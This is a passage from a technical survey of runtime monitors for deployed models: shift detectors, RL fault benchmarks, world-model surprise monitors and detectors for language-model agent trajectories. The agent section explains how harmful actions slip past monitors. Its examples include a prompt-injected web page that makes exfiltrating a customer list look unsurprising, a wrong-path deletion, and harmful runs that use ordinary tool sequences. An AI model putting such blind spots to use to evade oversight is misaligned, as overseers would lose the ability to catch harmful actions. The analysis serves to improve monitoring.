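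Engineers can adjust the method when one kind of error does more harm than the other. One version sets separate limits for false alarms and false all-clears, and reports "unknown" when the evidence supports neither conclusion. Farid and colleagues suggest allowing up to 90% false alarms but only 10% false all-clears where safety is critical.

### Harmful and benign shifts

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, apply a similar idea to any model whose correct answers become known sooner or later. They call a shift harmful if it raises the model's average loss by more than a tolerance ε, and benign otherwise. The monitor raises an alarm when

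L_t > U + ε,

where U is an upper confidence limit on the loss before deployment and L_t is a lower confidence limit on the loss over the t cases since then.

An ordinary confidence limit holds for one check at a fixed time. If engineers check after every new case, each check adds a chance of a false alarm, and the overall false alarm rate rises well above the intended one. Podkopaev and Ramdas use limits that hold at all times at once, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen δ.

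They tested the monitor on a network that reads handwritten digits, using images they had blurred, shifted sideways or overlaid with a zigzag line. Shifting looks like the mildest of the three changes to a person, but it was the only one that consistently caused a serious drop in the network's accuracy. In a test with photographs, only the thickest of three levels of fog was consistently harmful. People therefore can't reliably judge how much a change will affect a network by how conspicuous it looks to them.

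More harmful shifts also trigger the alarm sooner. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that, for a related method, the expected delay in detecting a shift is shorter when the shift increases the loss more.

### Harm that has already happened

These tests can raise an alarm only after losses occur. Five failed grasps are acceptable if they reveal that bowls are different, but five crashed drones may not be. Farid and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest using predicted losses instead, which is close to what EvoEye does for collisions.

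Delayed or expensive labels are easier to work around. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, have a second model label most of the cases and use a few true labels to correct its bias. In the simplest version,

estimated loss = (loss by the model's labels on unlabelled cases) + (true loss on labelled cases) − (loss by the model's labels on labelled cases).

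Suppose the second model's labels imply an error rate of 3% on 10,000 unlabelled cases. On 200 cases with true labels, its labels imply 2%, but the real error rate is 5%. The corrected estimate is 3 + (5 − 2) = 6%. The guarantee against false alarms holds however bad the second model is. But if that model never recognises a certain kind of error, the correction can account for such errors only if some appear among the 200 cases.

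*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to monitor networks that make predictions from tables of data, without labels on the new data. The monitor briefly retrains the last part of the network to contradict its own predictions on a batch of new cases while still getting a set of familiar cases right. If the network can easily do both, its predictions on the new cases probably had little support, and the monitor raises an alarm. On 14 datasets, the method did at least as well as 15 other detectors on harmful shifts and was less prone to false alarms on benign ones. The paper's proof covers only extreme shifts, and its main condition failed on all ten datasets used to check it. The method also judges whole batches, so it can't warn about a single dangerous input.

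### Averages and catastrophes

One disaster among many successes may barely change an average. Suppose a drone delivery has a harm score of 1 if the drone kills someone and close to 0 otherwise. With 10,000 training environments and δ = 0.01, Farid and colleagues' bound can't be lower than 0.033, even if the drone never caused harm in training. In 1,000 deliveries, the drone would have to kill 72 people before the test raised an alarm at the 0.05 level. Any sensible operator would stop after the first death, so a separate rule for catastrophes should override the average.

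Long records of success cause a similar problem. Suppose a model's error rate is 1% over 100,000 cases and then jumps to 20%. If the tolerance is 5 percentage points, the running average passes 6% only after another 35,700 cases. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy, which is to start a new test at every step so that old successes don't count in the newer tests. This weakens the guarantee from a small chance of ever raising a false alarm to an average of at least 1/δ steps before a false alarm, or 20 steps for δ = 0.05.

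The expected-harm rule avoids both problems because it evaluates each input separately. But it requires a good estimate of p(harm | x), which is hard to get for rare harms.

### Rare harms and missing labels

To show with 95% confidence that a kind of situation leads to harm less than once in a thousand times, engineers need about 3,000 examples of it, none of them harmful. They would need that many for each kind of situation the monitor is supposed to distinguish. Ranking situations correctly isn't enough, because the rule compares each situation's probability of harm with 0.001.

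Simulation supplies more harmful examples but distorts the probabilities. In EvoEye's highway training data, 4.1% of frames came shortly before a collision. Suppose the share on real roads is one in a million, and EvoEye's score is an accurate probability for the simulated drives. A score of 0.5 then means the frame is about 23 times as likely to occur before a collision as at other times. On a real road, this gives a collision probability of about 0.00002, far below the threshold of 0.001. The score would have to reach about 0.98 to justify an alarm. Engineers can make this correction if they know how often real collisions occur, but it is valid only if simulated collisions look like real ones.

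Another solution is to predict a more common event that often comes before the harm, as KGFP does with missed detections of people. These events provide thousands of labels without anyone getting hurt, but a model that predicts them still doesn't directly predict the harm.

### Hazards that nobody listed

The most basic objection is that the rule, unlike a novelty detector, needs a list of harms, and some harms may be missing from it. The rule adds up p_k × C_k over the harms that engineers have thought of, so any other harm contributes zero. KGFP would give no weight to a missed lorry wheel in the road, because its labels cover only people. EvoEye's labels cover only collisions, so a car about to drive into deep floodwater may get a low score.

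The objection is weaker when engineers list outcomes instead of causes. Farid and colleagues' detector responded to wind even though their cost function depends only on the distance to obstacles, because anything that brings the drone closer to obstacles raises the cost. But unlisted outcomes still go undetected. A drone that kept well clear of every obstacle would get a perfect score under the same cost function even if its battery ran out over a crowd.

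One reply is to keep a plain novelty detector alongside the harm-based monitor and respond to an alarm from either. In the runway tests, adding the novelty monitor to the model-scope monitor raised the share of images with a caught error from 4.0% to 7.1%, but it also raised the share of wrongly rejected images from 6.6% to 20.2%. That is about 4.4 additional false alarms for each additional error caught. By the expected-harm rule, adding the novelty monitor is worthwhile if a missed error does more than 4.4 times as much harm as a false alarm, which is likely for a landing aircraft.

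That calculation treats every false alarm as equally damaging. But people begin to ignore a monitor that is usually wrong, so the thousandth false alarm may do more damage than the first. Dario and colleagues themselves consider the loss of availability too high for safety-critical use.

Engineers can make the novelty detector less disruptive by giving it a milder response. If the detector only slows the car down, and slowing down is a tenth as disruptive as an emergency stop, then slowing down is worthwhile at about a tenth of the probability of harm that would justify a stop. People can also review the flagged scenes later and add any new hazards they find to the list.

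The novelty detector can catch an unlisted hazard only if the hazard changes its score. Strong defocus blur changed the score reliably. The software made errors on 61.6% of these images, and the novelty monitor caught all of the errors, but only by rejecting every image. The model-scope monitor caught about a fifth of them. Under moderate blur similar to looking through frosted glass, the software made errors on 38.6% of images, and the novelty and model-scope monitors each caught errors on about 6% of images. Together, they missed errors on 27.5% of images and rejected another 21.4% that the software had handled correctly.

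## Monitoring robots and reinforcement learning agents

A program that labels photographs has no influence on the next photograph it receives, but a robot that turns left changes what its camera shows next. If it turns at the wrong moment, it may end up in a situation that never occurred in training, where another wrong turn is more likely. The same applies to any reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. (Reward is a number that engineers define to express the task, such as a car's speed minus a penalty for collisions.)

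Faults can also lie in how actions change the world. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, the controller brakes, and a second later the speed is still 20. Cars often travel at that speed and controllers often brake, so neither the speed nor the action is unusual. Only the combination reveals that the brakes have failed. To detect it, a monitor needs a model of

p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ),

the probability of the next state sₜ₊₁ given the current state sₜ and the action aₜ. A detector that scores each state separately can respond only once the car reaches an unusual position, which may be the middle of a junction.

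### Nine faults in a lunar lander

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on nine faults in LunarLander, a simple simulated spacecraft. At each step, a trained policy reads eight numbers, including the lander's position, speed and tilt, and fires the left, right or main engine, or none. The researchers fitted each detector to 30 normal runs of up to 500 steps, then tested it on 20 runs with each fault. The fault always began at step 166.

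Some detectors' scores drift during a normal flight. One detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories diverge, separated late steps from early ones with an AUROC of 0.812 even without a fault. Mittag and colleagues therefore compared each score from a faulty flight with the score at the same step of a matching flight without the fault. This comparison reduced the detector's average AUROC from 0.901 to 0.539.

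The table shows the detector with the highest AUROC for each fault and how long it took to raise an alarm. A run without an alarm counts as 334 steps, the time left after the fault begins.

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Average delay (steps) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Noise in the readings | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Readings that drop to zero | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.0 |
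| Readings shifted to a new range | Density estimate | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Delayed readings | PEDM | 0.697 | 322.8 |
| Stuck engine command | Density estimate | 0.919 | 45.3 |
| All movements amplified | PEDM | 0.927 | 297.3 |
| Amplification that builds up gradually | PEDM | 0.869 | 326.1 |
| Movements amplified only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 334.0 |

The autoencoder doesn't lead in any row. Its average AUROC of 0.705 put it fifth of the eight detectors. PEDM, which had the highest average (0.874), models transitions. Several networks each make several random guesses at the next state, and the score is the squared error of the closest guess:

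score = min ‖sₜ₊₁ − ŝₜ₊₁‖².

A transition is therefore unusual only if none of the guesses comes close to it.

When only the main engine's effect changed, PEDM raised no alarm in any of the 20 flights. Its threshold is very strict because it equals the highest score on a held-out set of normal transitions. A looser threshold wouldn't have helped much, because to catch 95% of the steps after the fault began, PEDM would also have had to flag 88% of normal steps. CUSUM, a detector that adds up deviations over time, did raise alarms in these flights, but its AUROC was 0.470, so the alarms were probably not a response to the fault.

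The scoring may explain part of the low AUROC. Every step after the fault begins counts as anomalous, even when the main engine is off and the lander moves normally. If the engine fires on a fraction q of these steps, a detector that perfectly recognises the altered movements, and nothing else, has an AUROC of q + (1 − q) × 0.5. With q = 0.27, this is only about 0.64. The lack of alarms is therefore clearer evidence of a practical failure than the AUROC.

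The density estimate detected the stuck engine command best, even though it measures only how common a state is, because repeating the wrong action soon pushes the lander into unusual states. Mittag and colleagues caution that the result reflects these consequences of the fault and doesn't diagnose the engine. This kind of alarm is useful only if an unusual state comes well before a crash.

### Detectability and lost reward

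Mittag and colleagues don't report how much reward the faulty flights lost or how many crashed, so their results can't show whether detectors find dangerous faults more easily than harmless ones.

The five faults in the top rows of the table couldn't have affected the flights. The researchers edited the readings after a normal flight had finished, so the policy never received the noisy or delayed values. The AUROC of 0.999 for sensor noise therefore comes from flights that the noise did not affect.

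The other four faults began during the flight, and the best AUROC for these ranged from 0.636 to 0.927. This doesn't prove that dangerous faults are harder to detect, because noise in a real lander's sensors would also reach the policy and could cause a crash.

PEDM detected larger faults better, with an AUROC of 0.608 when movements were 15% larger than normal and 0.927 when they were 2.2 times as large as normal. But a policy might cope with a large change and crash after a small one, for example if the small change comes just before touchdown.

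The benchmark already contains most of what engineers would need to measure harm. For each live fault, there is a matching flight without it, so the hazard of a faulty run could be

h = max(0, reward without the fault − reward with the fault).

LunarLander's reward includes a penalty for crashing, so h would be large for a crash and near zero for a fault that the policy corrects. Engineers could use these weights to calculate a hazard-weighted miss rate for each detector, but they would first have to rerun the five edited faults with the policy reading the faulty values.

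### Fifteen detectors in six environments

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, compared fifteen detectors in six simulated environments. These were the lander, a swinging two-link arm (Acrobot), three walking or running robots and a version of the video game Breakout. The researchers trained ten policies in each environment.

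Their new detector, ACTI, uses two networks. One predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the other works backwards from the next state to the current one. ACTI takes the difference between the two log-likelihoods, iₜ, and measures how far it is from its normal value at that step:

zₜ = |iₜ − μ(t)| ÷ σ(t).

μ(t) and σ(t) are the average and standard deviation at step t of normal runs. The final score is the average of z over the last 20 steps.

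ACTI had the highest average AUROC, 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM and 0.861 for an autoencoder that reconstructs single states. A version of ACTI without the backward network had nearly the same AUROC and raised alarms about two steps sooner, so Mittag and colleagues recommend that version. Averaging over 20 steps instead of using one raised the AUROC by 0.040 in tests with medium-sized faults.

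Information about the action added only 0.010, probably because the policies nearly always choose the same action in a given state, so the state already provides most of that information. The gain might be larger in a system that varies its actions more.

The average of 0.958 covers only four faults: noise, readings that drop to zero, readings shifted to a new range, and a stuck command. Mittag and colleagues restricted the main comparison to faults whose size they could control in all six environments. Most of the faults that were hardest to detect on the lander did not meet this condition. The table shows results for some of these harder faults, averaged over five fault sizes, in the environments where the researchers could test them.

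| Environment and fault | State autoencoder | Best of 15 detectors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lander, all movements amplified | 0.589 | 0.805 |
| Lander, gradual amplification | 0.552 | 0.729 |
| Lander, delayed readings | 0.507 | 0.733 |
| Acrobot, altered effect of one action | 0.502 | 0.645 |
| Breakout, altered effect of one action | 0.450 | 0.897 |

The autoencoder performs close to chance in most of these tests. For example, a delayed reading is a normal state that arrives at the wrong time, so an autoencoder can reconstruct it as well as any other normal state.

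The follow-up also reports short delays, but these depend partly on false alarms. The thresholds let about 5% of normal steps trigger an alarm. An alarm that went off at random on 5% of steps would come about 19 steps after the fault on average, without detecting anything. PEDM's average delay was 12.5 steps and ACTI's was 11.1. (ACTI's advantage over random alarms is larger than these figures suggest, because averaging over 20 steps makes its false alarms occur in clusters with long gaps between them.)

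Mittag and colleagues set the sizes of the faults before they ran any detectors, so they could not choose sizes that favoured their own. They defined size by how much a fault changed the data, such as the distance between faulty and normal states, not by how much harm it did. None of the fifteen detectors uses the reward, so their scores stayed exactly the same when the researchers changed only the reward. A modified CUSUM that uses the reward detected the larger changes with an AUROC of 0.96.

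### Surprise in a world model

Many reinforcement learning agents already contain a world model, which predicts the agent's next observations and rewards from its past observations and actions. The agent practises in these predictions instead of in the real world. Engineers can also use the model for monitoring, by comparing its predictions with what happens and treating a large error, or surprise, as a sign of novelty.

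Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, built such a monitor on DreamerV3, an algorithm that trains a world model and a policy together. At each step, the model predicts the next n = 15 steps. Once these have passed, the monitor calculates two errors:

observation error = (1/nd) × Σ |x̂ − x|, summed over n steps and d variables

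reward error = (1/n) × Σ |r̂ − r|, summed over n steps.

x and r are the actual values of an observed variable and of the reward, and x̂ and r̂ are the predictions. The monitor raises an alarm if either error is more than three standard deviations from its recent average. The robot then resumes training until its behaviour stabilises.

Domberg and Schildbach track both the reward error and the observation error because each has a different weakness. Rewards can be sparse or delayed, so the reward error may rise too late. The observation error can rise earlier, but it doesn't reflect how much a change affects the task. When they moved a policy from simulation to a real one-tenth-scale model car, the observation error surged immediately and the reward fell soon afterwards.

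Domberg and Schildbach then put socks on the car's rear wheels, which reduced the grip. The car sometimes spun in corners and its reward fell by about 20%. The average observation error stayed low, although the error in one variable, the speed at which the car rotates, peaked clearly. They suspect that averaging hid this peak, just as averaging over pixels hides a small object. If a car had 50 variables with equal normal errors, a fivefold error in one of them would raise the average by only 8%.

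The reward error gives more weight to changes that matter, because the car's reward depends on its speed and on collisions. But it measures how much the reward differs from the prediction, not whether the reward is low. If the car is about to hit a wall exactly as its world model predicts, the reward error is zero. An unexpectedly good result also raises the error as much as an equally unexpected bad one. To detect harm, engineers should also monitor the reward itself, just as Farid and colleagues' cost-based test monitors a robot's average cost.

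Retraining removes the alarm whether or not the car is safe, as it does with Aslam and colleagues' novelty detector. In this experiment, the policy learned to drive more slowly and stopped slipping, but a policy that kept slipping would also become predictable. Retraining also requires the robot to keep acting after an alarm, and Domberg and Schildbach warn that learning by trial and error means making the same mistake several times. They consider it reasonable for a damaged factory robot to adapt only enough to reach a safe place and wait for a mechanic.

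The experiments show the errors and recovery that followed faults the researchers introduced, but they don't measure how often the monitor raises false alarms in months of ordinary driving. Because its baseline follows recent errors, the monitor may also miss slow changes. If grip declines gradually over a week, the recent average can rise along with the error, which then never exceeds that average by three standard deviations.

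### Objects that vanish from the world model

World models that work from camera images are often trained like autoencoders, with a decoder that rebuilds each image from a short code. Training therefore favours large objects and backgrounds.

Okada and Taniguchi (2020) describe in *Dreaming* how Dreamer, the predecessor of DreamerV3, often failed to reconstruct small or thin objects in the right place, even when the task depended on them. They call this "object vanishing" and attribute it to how little such objects add to the pixel error.

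Object vanishing is worse for monitoring than a small object missing from a separate autoencoder, because Dreamer's policy and world model use the same latent code. If an obstacle is missing from that code, the policy can't avoid it and the world model can't predict it. As in an ordinary autoencoder, the resulting error becomes part of the normal scores, so the monitor misses the obstacle too.

*Dreaming* removes the decoder that rebuilds images and instead trains the network to match each code to the correct image among many others. A small object can affect this matching if it distinguishes one image from another. Okada and Taniguchi report that the method scored best on five simulated tasks in which Dreamer suffered from object vanishing. But without a decoder, a monitor has no predicted image to compare with the real one, so it would have to measure surprise in the codes and could detect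 only the differences they preserve.

Another approach keeps the decoder but limits what it has to rebuild. In *Make the Pertinent Salient*, Kim, Lanier and colleagues (2024) masked everything irrelevant in the target images, leaving only parts such as the robot arm and the object it has to move. A person marks the relevant parts in as few as one to ten example images, and a segmentation network (one that outlines objects) marks them in the remaining images.

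The mask greatly increases the weight of a small object. If it leaves 400 pixels of a 64×64 image uncovered, a 6×6 object makes up 9% of what the decoder has to rebuild, instead of 0.9%. To handle mistakes in the mask, Kim and colleagues have the world model predict its own. They ignore the error at pixels where the two masks disagree in a way that suggests the segmentation network has wrongly hidden something.

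Hiding whatever the task doesn't involve makes sense for control, but it can also hide the hazards a monitor should detect. Someone who prepares masks for a robot that stacks boxes may mark the arm and the boxes but not a child's hand on the table. The decoder then never has to rebuild a hand, so little in training pushes the world model to represent one. To use such a model as a monitor, engineers would have to mark possible hazards as well as the objects the task requires.

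### Learning where to look

Islam and Huber (2026), in *TaskSense*, have the model learn its own mask. TaskSense divides a 64×64 image into an 8×8 grid and gives each square a weight between 0 and 1, based on the model's code for the previous moment. It multiplies the image by these weights before encoding it, and the decoder rebuilds only this filtered image. The training loss is

L = L_dynamics + L_reconstruction + 0.1 × L_sparse + L_inverse.

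L_dynamics is the usual loss for predicting the next code. L_sparse is the average weight, so it encourages the network to ignore as much as possible. L_inverse is a small network's error in predicting the agent's action from the change between two successive images. Without L_inverse, the model could reduce the loss by ignoring nearly everything.

In a task where a simulated two-legged cheetah has to run, the trained model gave high weights to the legs and low weights to the body and background. When Islam and Huber removed L_inverse, the weights spread over the image.

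The paper compared TaskSense with DreamerV3 on six simulated control tasks, with five training runs for each. When a random photograph replaced the background at every step, TaskSense earned more reward on all six tasks, averaging 490 against DreamerV3's 397. The paper describes the two methods as matched on plain backgrounds, but TaskSense averaged 708 and DreamerV3 averaged 777. Most of that difference came from two running tasks, including one where TaskSense earned 474 and DreamerV3 earned 724. Ignoring parts of the image therefore seems to reduce reward when there is little to distract the agent.

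Islam and Huber acknowledge that the features that best predict an agent's actions may not be those that matter most for its reward. This problem is more serious for hazards. A forklift crossing a robot's path moves the same way whatever the robot does, so it reveals little about the robot's last action. Attending to the forklift would therefore do little to reduce L_inverse, and it would increase L_sparse. The model could still learn from the reward to attend to the forklift, but only after enough collisions or near misses in training.

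If the forklift's squares have a weight near zero, the forklift is missing from both the code and the image that the decoder has to rebuild, so a surprise monitor inside TaskSense would have no error to detect. Pixel reconstruction leaves an error where an object is missing, even if the average hides it. Islam and Huber tested the agents' task performance but not the model's hazard detection, so the size of this effect is unknown.

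### Failed tasks and safety violations

Vision-language-action policies are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Several monitors for these policies predict failure instead of detecting novelty. SAFE learns from failed runs, VLA-FAIL does not need them, and SAFECAST addresses conditions that have changed since training.

A monitor can learn from failed runs which deviations matter, but engineers have to let the robot fail to collect them, and the next failure may be of a different kind. A monitor that learns only from successes doesn't need failed runs. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) gives the example of FAIL-Detect, which treats failure detection as novelty detection over a sequence of steps. Like other novelty detectors, it may raise a false alarm when a robot finds a new but successful way to grasp a cup.

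In failure detection, harm means a failed task, which isn't the same as danger. A robot that puts a cup down in the wrong place has failed without hurting anyone. If a robot delivers the cup but hits someone's hand on the way, the run counts as a success unless the definition of failure includes contact with people.

SEVI, Shithil and Liu's own system, protects a robot that is still learning by trial and error, and it defines harm separately from the task. In one experiment, a robot arm had to plug a USB connector into a computer, and entering a forbidden area above the motherboard or pressing too hard counted as a violation. In two simulated tasks, violations included dropping a block and jamming a nut.

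A network called the safety critic estimates the risk of each action before the robot carries it out:

Q(sₜ, aₜ) = cₜ + (1 − cₜ) × γ × (average of Q at the next step).

Here cₜ is 1 if a violation occurs at step t and 0 otherwise. The factor γ is 0.99, so a violation that is certain to occur k steps ahead has a risk of 0.99ᵏ. The critic also estimates its own uncertainty, which is high when the training data contain little evidence about similar situations. If the risk or the uncertainty exceeds its threshold, a separate recovery policy takes over and moves the robot to a safer position.

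The table shows the average number of unsafe events while the robot was learning each task. SERL is a learning method without a safety critic or recovery policy.

| Method | Removing a block from a stack | Fitting a nut | Inserting a USB connector |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SERL | 270 | 450 | 56 |
| SEVI, risk only | 234 | 360 | 32 |
| SEVI, risk and uncertainty | 154 | 310 | 15 |

Using both signals reduced unsafe events by 23.5% compared with risk alone and by 31.1% compared with uncertainty alone. Uncertainty alone allowed about 11% more unsafe events than risk alone, but it added useful information when combined with risk. It acts as a novelty detector for the safety critic because it can indicate when the critic's estimate of harm is unreliable. The full system also reached a higher final success rate on the USB task, 83% against 71% for SERL. The USB results come from only three training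 sessions per method, although the difference in unsafe events is large compared with the variation between sessions.

SEVI's thresholds would be unsuitable where people could get hurt. The risk threshold for the USB task was 0.65. If the estimates are accurate, a violation that is certain to happen triggers recovery only when it is within 42 steps, or 4.2 seconds, and a 50% chance of a violation never triggers it on risk alone. Under the expected-harm rule, a threshold of 0.65 is right only if a violation does about half as much harm as an unnecessary intervention. Shithil and Liu chose the thresholds that best separated 50 successful runs from 50 failures, rather than weighing these harms. They also count every unsafe event equally, so a hard blow to the motherboard counts the same as a force just above the limit.

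Shithil and Liu also tested the critic with unfamiliar objects on the table and new cable layouts. To check that these changes were large, they measured the Mahalanobis distance in the critic's features, which averaged about 1.2 in normal runs and was above 8.5 in the altered ones. SEVI doesn't use this distance to trigger recovery. A monitor that triggered recovery at a distance above 5, for example, would have flagged practically every altered run, including the safe ones.

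SEVI correctly passed 91% of the safe altered runs, but it missed 43% of the unsafe ones, compared with 18% under normal conditions. Which monitor is better depends on how bad a missed unsafe run is compared with a false alarm. If one altered run in ten is unsafe and an alarm always prevents the harm, flagging every altered run is better when a missed unsafe run is more than about 19 times as bad as a false alarm. An injured hand would be that much worse, though a bent USB connector might not be.

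## Monitoring language-model agents

A language-model agent writes messages and calls tools, which are programs that can search a database, send an email or delete a file. The text of a run, called its trajectory, may be thousands of words long. A harmless run and a harmful one may differ in a single argument, a value the agent passes to a tool, such as the recipient of an email.

Researchers have applied the premise of novelty detection to language models almost unchanged. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes a "natural appeal" in treating unsafe inputs as atypical of safe behaviour, whatever the kind of harm.

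### One changed argument

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each one a probability based on the tokens before it. The surprise of a whole trajectory is

−ln p(trajectory) = Σ −ln p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens),

measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

Suppose an office agent's runs average 5,000 tokens at 1 nat each, and the total varies between harmless runs with a standard deviation of 300 nats, which 6% differences in length would be enough to cause. In one run, the agent emails a customer list to a stranger instead of the manager. If the model gives the manager's address a probability of 0.5 and the stranger's 0.005, the change adds ln(0.5 ÷ 0.005) = 4.6 nats, or 0.015 standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, the AUROC for detecting the change is 0.504, and a threshold that flags 1% of harmless runs flags 1.04%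 of runs with the wrong recipient. As with the child in the road, the dangerous detail is a tiny share of the information in the input.

Dividing the total surprise by the length corrects for differences in length but not for differences in wording. If each token's surprise has a standard deviation of 2 nats and the tokens are independent, differences in wording give the total over 5,000 tokens a standard deviation of 2 × √5,000 = 141 nats, about thirty times the effect of the changed address.

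A harmful deletion can have a lower total surprisal than the correct one. Suppose the agent should delete "project/build/cache" but deletes "project" instead. If the rest of the path would have added 5 nats and stopping early adds 4, the harmful command's total is 1 nat lower.

Engineers could score each token separately. The stranger's address has a negative log-probability of 5.3 nats, but if 1% of the tokens in harmless runs score at least that high, every run contains about 50 of them. Checking only email recipients would reduce the false alarms, although a new customer's address may be just as improbable as a thief's. Choosing to check recipients and ignore greetings also depends on knowledge about harm, which the probabilities don't provide.

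The address may have a surprisal of less than 1 nat if the agent has just read a web page with a planted instruction to send the list there, because the earlier text makes the address likely.

### Three detectors built for agents

Three recent detectors use more structure than a sum over tokens. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) derives rules from normal tool calls. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) trains an autoencoder on good runs and also has it compare each run with the user's task. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model on labelled normal and anomalous runs, so it is a classifier rather than a novelty detector.

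| Detector | Learns from | Source of the test anomalies | F1 | F1 of simpler methods |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| TraceAegis | Normal runs of two simulated agents | Unfamiliar tool sequences, or familiar ones with mismatched content | 0.74–0.97 | 0.51–0.87 (language models without the rules) |
| Trajectory Guard | 5,752 good runs | GPT-5 added one to three wrong steps | 0.92 | 0.53–0.69 (plain unsupervised detectors) |
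| TrajAD | About 57,000 runs, half of them anomalous | A language model altered one step and continued the run | 0.82 | 0.31–0.70 (language models without the training) |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the tests differ and TrajAD's F1 averages the scores for normal and anomalous runs. Only Trajectory Guard's test included plain unsupervised detectors, which did badly. Those detectors averaged the numerical representations of a run's steps, and Advani attributes their failure to this averaging, which dilutes the anomalous steps.

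The test set had 1,000 good runs and 836 anomalous ones, so a program that flagged every run would have an F1 of 0.63. Two of the three plain detectors scored below that, at 0.53 and 0.55. A variational autoencoder did slightly better, at 0.69.

Trajectory Guard trains with the loss

L = L_match + 0.5 × L_rebuild.

L_match is low when a task's representation is closer to that of its own run than to those of other tasks' runs. L_rebuild is the error in reconstructing the sequence of steps. F1 on validation data was 0.75 with L_rebuild alone, 0.82 with L_match alone, and 0.92 with both. Much of the improvement over the plain detectors therefore probably comes from access to the user's request, which those detectors didn't receive.

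The F1 score fell from 0.96 for runs of two to five steps to 0.87 for runs of more than ten. Advani attributes this to representing every run with 128 numbers, regardless of its length. Real agents' runs can be much longer.

False alarms would also be a bigger problem in practice than in the test, where almost half the runs were anomalous. The published precision and recall imply that Trajectory Guard flagged about 5% of good runs. If one run in a thousand were anomalous, it would raise roughly 50 false alarms for each correct one. Advani also tested the detector on two outside collections of failures and attacks, where it caught 86% of one and 92% of the other. But *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) points out that these collections contain no normal runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

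TraceAegis needs only a record of what passes between an agent and its tools. It works in three steps:

1. It sorts the tools into levels by the order in which normal runs use them, and splits each run into short units that respect this order.
2. A language model summarises the conditions for each unit. For example, knee pain or arm pain leads to a referral to orthopaedics.
3. A new run triggers an alarm if it contains a unit that never occurred in the normal runs, or if the conditions for a familiar unit don't match.

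Liu, Ruan and colleagues tested TraceAegis on an agent that refers patients to hospital departments and on one that handles purchase requests. Each test had 150 abnormal runs with unfamiliar sequences of tool calls and 150 with familiar sequences but the wrong content, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry. On purchase requests, TraceAegis caught all the runs with unfamiliar sequences but missed 20 to 86 of those with familiar ones, depending on the language model it used. In the hospital test, four of the five language models caught slightly more of the runs with familiar sequences than of those with unfamiliar ones. Explicit conditions can therefore catch errors that the order of the tool calls doesn't reveal.

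Comparing the conditions may still miss a changed recipient. Under the comparison prompt, two sets of conditions match if at least one pair of items has a similar meaning, even if either set has extra items. This makes sense for symptoms, which patients describe in many ways. But if an agent emailed a file to both the manager and a stranger, the manager's address could be enough for a match.

### What the synthetic anomalies have in common with danger

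GPT-5 wrote Trajectory Guard's anomalies and was instructed to make steps that were logically inconsistent with the rest of the run. In one published example, an agent that is changing a customer's phone plan also searches for new apps to download. In another, it closes a music app halfway through a music task. These steps are out of place but harmless. Some other anomalies were dangerous, such as deleting a file at a risky path. An agent can also do harm with a step that fits its task, such as emailing the customer list to a stranger when the task is to email it to someone else. Advani acknowledges a risk of circularity in relying on anomalies that a language model wrote.

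TrajAD defines three types of anomaly: failing at the task, taking unnecessary steps, and continuing when the agent should stop. In one example, a household agent repeats a cleaning action. An agent that efficiently completes a harmful task would fit none of these types.

TrajAD might also be partly detecting a change in writing style. To make an anomalous run, Liu, Zhang and colleagues altered one step of a successful run and had a language model write everything after it, while the normal runs kept their original endings. TrajAD found the exact faulty step in 54% of cases, but this doesn't rule out the style explanation, because the style would change at the same step. Rewriting the endings of some normal runs with the same language model would test it. TrajAD transferred well to household tasks when its training excluded them, with an F1 of 0.83 against 0.71 for the untrained model, but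 those anomalies came from the same procedure.

In the TraceAegis tests, the more dangerous runs were mostly also the more novel ones. The runs with unfamiliar sequences included searches for sensitive files and attempts to create malicious scripts, whereas many of the familiar sequences led only to the wrong department. The tests therefore don't measure how well TraceAegis would detect a malicious run that uses the usual tools in the usual order. Large tumours pose the same difficulty because they are both conspicuous and dangerous.

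Other papers on agents acknowledge how narrow a range of anomalies they cover. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) fits its monitors to healthy runs and tests them on four kinds of injected failure, which it calls a deliberately narrow selection from the 14 kinds in an earlier study. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) notes that many detectors respond to changes in the shape of a run, such as repeated steps, but that an omission barely changes it. For example, an agent that skips a backup before deleting a database may produce a shorter but otherwise ordinary run.

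Real runs are a better source of anomalies, but they don't automatically show how harmful each anomaly is. *OpenClawBench* (2026) labels real runs with categories such as weak evidence and ignored errors. An ignored error could be a failed spelling check or a failed backup, so someone would still have to estimate how much harm each error could cause before computing a hazard-weighted miss rate.

### Unusual activations behind ordinary text

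Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to detect unusual behaviour from a model's internal activations instead of its text. The activations might reveal when a model writes a normal-looking answer for an abnormal reason. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents. It models the activations at each step of successful runs, then uses deviations from them to find the steps that caused other runs to fail.

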